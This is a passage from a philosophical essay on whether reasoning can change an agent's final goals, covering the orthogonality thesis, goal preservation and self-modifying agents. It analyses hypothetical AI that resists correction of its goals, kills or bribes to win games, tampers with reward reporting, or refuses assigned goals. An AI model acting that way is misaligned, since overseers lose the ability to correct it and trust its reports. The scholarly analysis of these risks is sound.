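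Sylvan's view seems right about building houses and eating sandwiches, but less convincing about going to the dentist. Having a tooth drilled isn't part of having healthy teeth, and it does more than put the patient in a position to have them. A patient can endure the drilling solely because of its effects without being irrational or alienated in any worrying way. Sylvan can correctly say that the patient acts for the sake of health, but this seems to add to the instrumental explanation rather than replace it.

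A decision theorist could also represent Sylvan's values by assigning utility to actions themselves, as with stealing. The regress applies to these values too. Sylvan allows that an action can be rational relative to the agent's ultimate values even if there are conclusive objections to those values. The chain of explanations then ends with the values a person holds dear, much as Hume's ends with what the person desires.

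### Why update beliefs but not desires?

Decision theory usually assumes that new information changes an agent's beliefs but not its final goals. In the standard model that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes, the agent updates its probabilities as information comes in, while a utility function represents its goals or values. A better weather forecast can change what someone decides to do, but not how much they mind getting wet.

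Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that the formal theory does not require an agent to respond to evidence by changing its probabilities. The agent could change its utilities instead.

The lecturer's choice between walking and taking the bus shows how this is possible. She initially puts the chance of rain at 0.8, and values a wet walk at −5, a dry walk at 5 and the bus at 0. Then she sees a patch of blue sky. Suppose this happens on one in ten rainy days and six in ten dry days. The overall probability of seeing a patch is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the new chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4.

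She could instead keep the chance of rain at 0.8 and multiply the values by the same factors. She would multiply the value of any outcome on a rainy day by 0.1/0.2, or one half, and the value of any outcome on a dry day by 0.6/0.2, or three.

| | Chance of rain | Value of a wet walk | Value of a dry walk | Expected utility of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the sky | 0.8 | −5 | 5 | −3 |
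| After, if she updates probabilities | 0.4 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| After, if she updates utilities | 0.8 | −2.5 | 15 | 1 |

The bus is still worth 0, so she walks in both cases. This works in general because expected utility multiplies each probability by a value, and it makes no difference to the product which of the two absorbs the evidence. If *s* is a state of the world, *e* the evidence and *a* an action,

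$$\sum_s P(s \mid e)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s P(s)\left[\frac{P(e \mid s)}{P(e)}\,U(a,s)\right]$$

The left side changes the probabilities, while the right side changes only the utilities. An observer who saw only her choices couldn't tell which she had done.

The obvious objection is that the lecturer who changes her utilities still thinks rain is very likely, although she has just seen evidence against it, so she would give a worse answer if a colleague asked her about the weather. This is a good reason for her to change her beliefs, but it depends on the claim that beliefs should match the world, which is about what beliefs are for and isn't part of the mathematics. It also doesn't explain why her desires should stay fixed. Vassend argues that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires in response to evidence, and that there are good arguments for updating utilities too.

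The puzzle undermines any argument that final goals must be fixed because decision theory keeps them fixed. But the calculation doesn't show how reasoning could improve those goals. The lecturer's new utilities came entirely from evidence about rain, and they lead to the same choices as her old utilities combined with her new beliefs. If she really came to care less about getting wet, she would choose differently even when the chance of rain was the same.

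In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) models changes in preference on Richard Jeffrey's account of uncertain evidence. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain, and then has to adjust their other beliefs about the cloth. Similarly, Callard's student might come to enjoy one symphony and then adjust her preferences about concerts, recordings and free evenings. A model like this can show how to make the rest of her preferences fit the change, but not that enjoying the symphony was an improvement, so Hume could accept the model without changing his view.

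## Whether a highly intelligent system would revise its goals

If Hume was right that reasoning can't show one final goal to be better than another, an agent could become more intelligent without acquiring better goals. Philosophers and AI researchers usually discuss this possibility using imaginary machines far more intelligent than any person, since such a machine would have the best chance of noticing that its goal was silly. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

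### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. A brilliant machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on one island.

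The word "nearly" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or easy to build into a machine. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as ideals like AIXI and as physically possible machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws from the thesis the modest conclusion that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular thing.

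Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that and still count the man as intelligent, because the man could be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

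The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation either. Even if some beliefs about what is good can move an agent without any desire, a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires that outweigh them. Bostrom argues similarly that even if objective moral facts exist and everyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine could plan extremely well but lack whatever ability is needed to understand them.

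This defence makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative, because it excludes from intelligence any ability that would improve an agent's final goals. Someone who included that ability would call the paperclip maximizer less intelligent. But the machine would be just as good at making paperclips, so Bostrom prefers the narrower meaning for predicting what machines will do.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

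Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligent machines switch between a narrow and a broad meaning. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent machines therefore pose an existential risk, meaning that they could lead to human extinction.

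Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so it has the abilities people have and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals, which is also what success definitions describe. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

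Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part, and the other parts might still affect an agent's goals. The argument therefore has to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and they try each meaning in turn.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them. Someone raised to maximize paperclips could come to think that this was a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligent machine from doing the same. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They find all four implausible,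 because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo play the board game Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a more dangerous chess computer, which realizes that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help it win. It might conclude that the safest plan is to kill everyone. According to Müller and Cannon, the computer has to consider things outside the game to think of this, and work out which of them are relevant, which raises the frame problem.

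Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that could take over the world would have to think like the general. They see no reason why a machine that can decide which goals matter now would not also consider whether its final goal matters.

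The example supports a weaker conclusion than they need. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so she has revised only an instrumental goal. She could be a brilliant general without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

### The thoughts of a Go player

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. According to the view they criticize, four of these are accessible to the system:

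- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would make it more likely to win.

The other ten thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible. They include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that some goals are better than others, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this division arbitrary. A system clever enough to think of bribery has to understand people very well, so it would be strange if it couldn't think about promises.

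Cannon asked for criticism of the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One commenter went through the list item by item from the point of view of an imaginary human player. She knows that she is in a simulation and that all the other real people are in secret prisons. If White wins a certain game of Go, they will go free, and if Black wins, their captors will torture them forever. The "people" around her in the simulation feel nothing. She would bribe Black's player without hesitation, make sure that nobody stopped her, and reject the suggestion that some things are more important than winning.

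This story makes the Go player's pattern of thought easier to understand, since the woman thinks the same way and is not stupid. But she cares about the game only because she cares about the prisoners, and she would lose interest if she learned they were already free. The improved AlphaGo has no further reason for wanting to win. The story therefore shows that an intelligent agent can treat a game as all-important, but not that one could do so for no further reason, which is what Müller and Cannon find hard to believe.

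### Häggström's answers

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the argument about risk by using instrumental intelligence in both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he responds to each of the four suggestions about why a superintelligent machine might keep its goal.

| Suggestion | Häggström's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
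| It can't reflect on its final goal | False | By definition, a superintelligence can do whatever people can do |
| It can, but never does | Uncertain | People seem to find such reflection useful, but it may depend on the machine's design |
| It reflects, but never revises the goal | True, with rare exceptions | It judges any new goal by its present one |
| It revises the goal, but doesn't act on the new one | False | A machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

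His case rests mainly on the third answer. Suppose the paperclip maximizer evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips each would lead to. A machine that aims to make paperclips will usually produce more of them than one that aims to preserve ecosystems, so it keeps its goal. The regress about final ends arises here too, but it stops at the first step because the agent has a single fixed standard.

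Researchers use the term "goal preservation" for an agent's tendency to keep its final goals. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant.

The same reasoning can occasionally lead the machine to give up its final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. It threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer agrees, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites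 its goal. Häggström adds that the maximizer might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a recent and controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

Bostrom also lists less exotic cases. An agent that misses out on good deals because others don't trust it could make honouring agreements one of its final goals and let others check that it has. An agent may also want to become compassionate, or find that storing a rarely needed part of its goals takes more resources than that part is worth. People who decide to have a child may not care much for children now, but expect to love the child for its own sake. In all these cases the agent's existing goals favour the change, as they do for Schmidtz's student who is looking for a career.

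### Could the machine see beyond its goal?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't realize that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which Lindenfors was questioning. The answer also makes it nearly true by definition that reflection doesn't change final goals.

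Müller and Cannon point to the fact that people revise their goals, but this is not decisive either. Häggström suggests that people try out one goal after another because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compares them to someone lost in unfamiliar country who wonders whether they have seen a mountain before, and compares an agent with an explicit utility function to someone with a map and a satellite navigator, who doesn't need to wonder. Another commenter replied that this applies only to agents that have such a function. Because of this difference, one shouldn't infer from human experience that a paperclip maximizer would change its mind, or from the paperclip maximizer how a machine with many vague and conflicting goals would behave.

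Häggström also clears up an ambiguity in the list of thoughts. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also come to accept it. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligent Go player. But if a thought is false, more intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept it. The thought that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, isn't strongly accessible to anyone who knows much about the moon.

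One of the ten supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, and killing everyone does not change that number, killing everyone has zero utility. The machine would then reject the thought because it is false.

But Müller and Cannon explained in the discussion that by "utility" they meant Jeremy Bentham's idea of more pleasure and less pain. Häggström therefore considers versions of the claim whose meaning doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, or would break the Ten Commandments more often. The machine could work out that both are true and carry on with its plan, because neither matters to its goal. This seems the strongest part of his reply, because it holds even if the machine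 understands everything that people understand about ethics.

### What moral realism would change

A machine might respond differently if some goals were objectively better than others. This would not be enough by itself, though. According to Häggström, three controversial claims would all have to be true:

- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are (a form of moral cognitivism).
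- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a form of moral internalism).

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maximizer will probably drop its goal, and most of his argument for goal preservation fails. He is sceptical but leaves the question open. If only the first two claims hold, the machine could know that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who is a moral realist accepts this possibility and points out that the orthogonality thesis is about combining intelligence with goals, not with beliefs about ethics.

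Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the thesis might have to be relativists. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't improve a goal, so even general intelligence could be combined with any goal. But then, they argue, someone who calls human extinction a risk can mean only that it is bad by their own ethics, and can't discuss the matter with anyone who disagrees. Häggström considers this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. He is right that such arguments don't need an objective standard. People can persuade each other by pointing out that one thing they care about conflicts with another. But this works because people care about many things, so it wouldn't work on a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

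There may also be a middle position, which Häggström credits to Armstrong. Suppose an agent keeps reflecting on its goals and changing them until it no longer wants to. It could end up with almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true and only one if the Tall Order is true, but the number of possible final goals could also be somewhere in between. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both remain nationalists however intelligent they became, whereas someone who values all beings equally but eats meat might have to change one or the other. This fits the earlier point that coherence can rule out some combinations of goals without showing which is best.

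### Three ways to value a future with a different goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies goal preservation mathematically. At each step, the agent in the model chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be its current one. The model exaggerates the agent's power to change itself by letting it make any change at any time. If even this agent keeps its goal, agents with fewer opportunities to change their goals will keep theirs too.

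Before it chooses, the agent has to put a value on futures in which its utility function is different. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to do this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ignorant}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ignorant}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{realistic}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]
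\end{aligned}$$

Here *t* is the present step, *u_t* is the agent's present utility function, and *u_{k+1}* is the one it will have chosen by the end of step *k*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. 𝔼 is an expected value. An "ignorant" expectation assumes that the agent's present policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, while a "realistic" one accounts for how the change will affect its behaviour.

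One of their examples is an agent whose goal is to win at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value of 1. Suppose it has ten games left, gets 1 for each win, and expects to win nine if it keeps its goal. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to play well and will lose all ten. If we ignore the discount factor, the three agents value the two options as follows.

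| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 9 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent judges each game by the utility function it will have when the game is played, so it values ten defeats at 10. The ignorant agent judges the games by its present function but wrongly expects to go on playing well. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it expects to lose and counts the defeats as bad.

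Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold in general. Switching to the utility function that gives 1 for everything is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent expects the same value whether or not it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

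Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. The theorems show that goal preservation requires the agent both to foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and to judge the future by its present goal. More intelligence helps with foresight, but it doesn't determine which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would change its goal even if it correctly predicted its later behaviour, so it would switch knowing that it would lose every game.

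The chess agent's switch suggests that changing one's goals is not in itself a sign of intelligence, because a hedonistic agent readily changes its goal without finding anything wrong with it.

The model assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out that a realistic agent might cheat in another way, by tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. And because the model assumes that the agent's beliefs are separate from its utility function, it can't be evidence that intelligence and goals are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same objection to decision theory in general, and rejects stories about paperclip maximizers as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a good reason to expect no such machine in practice, but the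 orthogonality thesis is only that such a machine is possible.

Goal preservation isn't always desirable either. If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore looks for ways to construct goals that an agent would let other people revise. This doesn't require the agent itself to reflect on its goals.

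### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives this view some support. It describes an interpretation of the requirement to take the necessary means on which an agent can restore coherence by dropping the goal. For example, Jo, who plans to kill Jay, could do so by giving up that plan.

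A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Suppose she knows this and doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational, because she paints while she has the goal and stops once she no longer has it. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues reply that abandoning a goal can't make her fail to achieve it while she still has it. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

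The critic seems right about Marian if she just wants the wall to end up blue. Leaving the button alone would then be like throwing away the paint. But someone who craves ice cream may be glad to lose the craving, because they want ice cream only while they crave it. A father who wants his daughter to be safe, by contrast, would refuse a pill that made him stop caring, because he wants her to be safe whether or not he cares. The paperclip maximizer resembles the father, since it wants there to be paperclips whatever it wants later.

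On this account, an agent preserves its goal because of what the goal is, not merely because the agent is good at finding means. This is close to the mathematical model's result, and the claim left to Southan and colleagues is then narrow but defensible. Southan accepts in the discussion that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons.

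Other recent work also suggests that goal preservation is a tendency rather than a law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards keeping its desires even if they are picked at random. Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. He examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the conclusions about danger that people draw from these arguments.

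### Reflecting, being able to revise and wanting to

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three conditions as one. An agent may reflect on whether its goal is good, be able to change the goal, or be motivated to change it, and each of these can be true without the others.

| Agent | Reflects on its final goal | Can change it | Is motivated to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No |
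| Hedonistic chess agent | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Paperclip maximizer | Perhaps | Yes | Only if this leads to more paperclips |
| Addict who wants to stop wanting the drug | Yes | Not easily | Yes |

Müller and Cannon make a good case that a machine able to outwit humanity could also understand the question of whether its goal was worth pursuing. Their argument gives much less support to the idea that the machine would be motivated to change its goal, because that depends on what it already cares about or on a demanding form of moral realism.

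A critic on LessWrong offered a computable version of AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent with a stable goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about goals at all. AIXI shows that an agent can succeed in a huge range of environments without reflecting on its final goal, but it doesn't show what an agent that did reflect would do.

A definition of intelligence that includes the choice of final goals therefore has to specify what a system must be able or disposed to do. It should not require the system to actually revise its goals. Andrew Wiles spent years trying to prove Fermat's last theorem, and he would not have been more intelligent if he had kept changing his mind about whether to prove it. Requiring the system to be motivated by good reasons to revise its goals is more plausible, but that needs some account of what makes one final goal better than another. Requiring only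 the ability to reflect on its goals is easiest to defend, though the paperclip maximizer could have that ability too.

### Judging goals as a form of intelligence

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) propose in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could itself count as a form of intelligence. They call the opposite view the instrumentality thesis and attribute it to Legg and Hutter, Russell, and Bostrom. On this view, intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and being good at judging ends is separate from intelligence.

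Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support the proposal by arguing that "intelligence", like "health", both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so a definition always reflects somebody's view of which abilities are valuable. Choosing the instrumentality thesis encourages people to build machines that pursue their designers' goals very well and can't question those goals. A broader definition would encourage them to build machines that could form their own view of an assigned goal, object to it and perhaps refuse to pursue it. They see the choice between these futures as a question of values, which technical experts shouldn't settle alone.

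This is a fair point about what to build, but wanting machines to have an ability is not by itself a reason to call that ability intelligence. A defender of the success definition could agree that judging goals is valuable but call it wisdom rather than intelligence. Being able to object to a goal isn't enough for good judgement either, since a paperclip maximizer in charge of a hospital would object strongly to its assigned goal of curing patients.

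Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for better judgement in groups rather than in single agents. They draw on John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who see democracy as a way of using intelligence to solve shared problems. Anderson cites a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had household work to do. Leaving women out made the groups less fair and less efficient.

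Women who joined such a group could tell it about better ways to protect the forest, which would help it reach its existing goal. They could also object that the goal ignored what they needed the forest for. Such objections can lead a group to discover that its goal is bad, even if no member began with a standard for ranking final goals. But this works only if the members already give some weight to each other's interests, or if the rules force them to. A committee of paperclip maximizers, for example, could give every member a vote and still discuss only how to make more paperclips.

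## Machines that generate their own goals

Since the 1980s, AI researchers have designed machines that set some of their own goals. Their designers give them a few general motives, and the machines work out more specific goals from these as circumstances change. They usually don't choose between final goals the way a student might choose between medicine and music.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

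In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) sort things into three nested classes. An object is anything that has features and can do something, even if all it can do is hold liquid. An agent is an object that serves a goal, which may be somebody else's. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can produce goals.

By this standard, a cup is an agent while somebody is using it to store coffee. A waiter who finds a half-full cup on a café table will leave it if he thinks it still serves a customer's purpose, and otherwise clear it away. Whether the cup has a goal depends on who is looking at it, as with Sutton's thermostat. Adlam and colleagues use "agent" far more strictly, requiring a world model and a comparison of alternatives.

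A goal is a describable state of affairs, such as having the money from a certain bank. Greed is a motivation, which can give someone the goal of robbing the bank but isn't itself a state of affairs. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres, but it switches to recharging when its battery runs low and decides to pause when it is about to overheat.

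Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to stop a regress. The cup gets its goal from the person drinking the coffee, and a program gets its goal from the programmer. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Motivations end the chain because they don't derive from anything else in the agent. This doesn't make them good motivations, because this regress is about where goals come from, while the regress about final goals was about what justifies them.

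*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes how motivations produce goals. Each of an agent's motivations has a strength that can change over time. The agent has a store of possible goals, and it estimates how much achieving each set of them would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has. It then adopts the set with the highest estimate.

Suppose the robot's motivations have strengths of 4 for achievement, 7 for hunger and 2 for self-preservation, and that each stored goal would fully satisfy one of them. The robot will recharge, because that removes 7 points of motivation. Once its hunger has fallen to 1, it goes back to fitting tyres, which now has the greatest effect. The robot can also drop a goal if doing so would satisfy its motivations better, a step that the belief-desire-intention loop lacked. But it can select only goals that are already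 in its store, and Luck and d'Inverno treat its range of motivations as fixed and innate.

An agent with several motivations may generate more goals than it has time to think about. Luc Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis was about how an agent should process them. It grew out of *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991), whose main example is a robot nursemaid. Generating goals is only a small part of what such an agent has to do. It also has to assess each new motive, schedule when to deliberate about it, and plan. If the nursemaid stopped to consider every new need, it would never finish feeding anyone, but if it finished every job before considering the next, it could miss an emergency. Bold and cautious agents faced the same trade-off when deciding whether to reconsider a plan. Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright (1994), in *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management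 Processes*, add that the agent's goals, desires and intentions may be unrelated and at different stages of processing.

### Adopting somebody else's goal

A machine can have a lot of freedom without having any goals of its own. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. A robot vacuum that finds its own way round a room has some executive autonomy. It would need its own reasons for cleaning to have motivational autonomy. In a later comment in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), Castelfranchi says that an agent with motivational autonomy follows its own internal motives rather than merely executing orders with some freedom about when and how.

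Autonomous agents can still work for others, but according to Castelfranchi, they adopt another agent's goal only if this serves some goal they already have. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) defines adopting a goal as coming to have it because one believes that somebody else has it. A baker who bakes a cake for a customer has adopted the customer's goal, and will stop if the customer no longer wants a cake. The baker may do this for money, as Adam Smith supposed, or because the two of them are organizing a party together. Castelfranchi also allows for rarer cases of altruism, so an agent's own reasons don't have to be selfish.

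Promises and threats can give an agent a reason to adopt a goal, but not a reason to hold a belief. An offer of £50 can give someone a reason to paint a fence, but not to believe the fence is already painted. Castelfranchi therefore proposes a double filter against outside influence. The agent believes new information only if it is relevant and credible, and adopts a requested goal only if it serves one of the agent's existing goals.

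Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, agree that autonomous agents adopt other agents' goals to further their own ends, but they treat autonomy as all or nothing. They count an agent as autonomous only if it can generate its own goals, whether or not it needs help to achieve them. For Castelfranchi, an agent is autonomous from someone in some respect. His view is more useful for describing real machines, because a machine might decide what to practise today but have no influence over why it practises at all.

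Designers can too easily build a robot that meets Castelfranchi's condition. If the robot's only motive is to please its owner, every order it obeys serves a goal it already has. It then meets the condition as well as the baker does, although it will do whatever its owner says. The condition excludes such a robot only if its motive to please doesn't count as its own.

### Practising self-set goals

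In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Usually a programmer decides what earns a reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys programs that set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. These programs are called autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Children's play inspired the idea, since children spend much of their time on problems that nobody has set them.

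An autotelic agent represents each goal as a pair. One part is a compact description of the goal, *z_g*, and the other is a function *R_g* that scores how well the agent has achieved it. Suppose a robot arm wants to move a block to a certain point on a table. The description is the coordinates of that point, and the score for a state *s* could be

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

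where φ(*s*) is where the block is, *D* is the distance between two points and ε is how close counts as success, for instance 3 cm.

The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It observes its surroundings.
2. It samples a goal, such as having the block 20 cm to the left.
3. It tries to reach the goal, using a goal-conditioned policy like those in the theorems about world models.
4. It scores the attempt with its own function.
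5. It updates its policy, and in more advanced versions also its way of representing and sampling goals.

The agent can learn even from a failed attempt. If the block ends up 50 cm to the left, the agent has failed at its goal but found out how to move a block 50 cm. It can store the attempt as a success at that other goal. Colas and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the amount of experience such agents need.

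Sampling goals at random would waste most of the agent's time, because some goals are trivial and others are impossible. Many autotelic agents therefore favour goals on which they are making progress. Suppose the robot arm has three goals and compares its success rates before and after a period of practice. One rule in the survey multiplies the progress on a goal by the share of attempts that still fail:

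$$v = (1 - SR) \times LP$$

Here *SR* is the current success rate and *LP* is the learning progress, the size of the change in the success rate.

| Goal | Success before | Success after | Learning progress | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 90% | 91% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| Stack ten blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agent practises stacking two blocks. If it divided its time in proportion to *v*, it would spend over 99% of that time on this goal. It should still try the tower of ten occasionally, because that may become possible once it is good at stacking two. When it has mastered stacking two, its progress on that goal falls to zero and it moves on to another.

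The rule also counts a decline in success as progress, because the agent needs to notice when it is forgetting something. If its success rate at pushing the block later drops from 91% to 70%, *v* for that goal rises to 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063. That is about seventy times its earlier value, so the agent may well practise pushing the block again.

A simpler rule, picking goals of medium difficulty, can keep an agent practising something it can't learn. An agent that tried to make a coin land heads would succeed half the time however long it practised, so this rule would never make it stop. The progress rule would soon make it give up, because its learning progress would be close to zero.

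### How much of the goal is the agent's own?

Most of the agents in the survey select goals from a space defined by an engineer, such as all the points on the table. An agent can instead draw its goals from situations it has experienced, but then it never aims at anything very new. An algorithm called IMAGINE avoids this limit by recombining the words of goals the agent met in training. For example, an agent that knows about growing plants and about blue objects might set itself the goal of growing something blue. Colas and colleagues report that agents with this ability explored more and handled new goals better.

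Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers supply the goal descriptions and scoring functions. They also point out that an ordinary agent often counts as autotelic if one treats the mechanism that picks its goals as part of the agent. For example, the program Agent57 has a mechanism that adjusts the balance between two kinds of reward before each attempt at a task. One could describe this as choosing a goal, although its developers didn't describe it that way.

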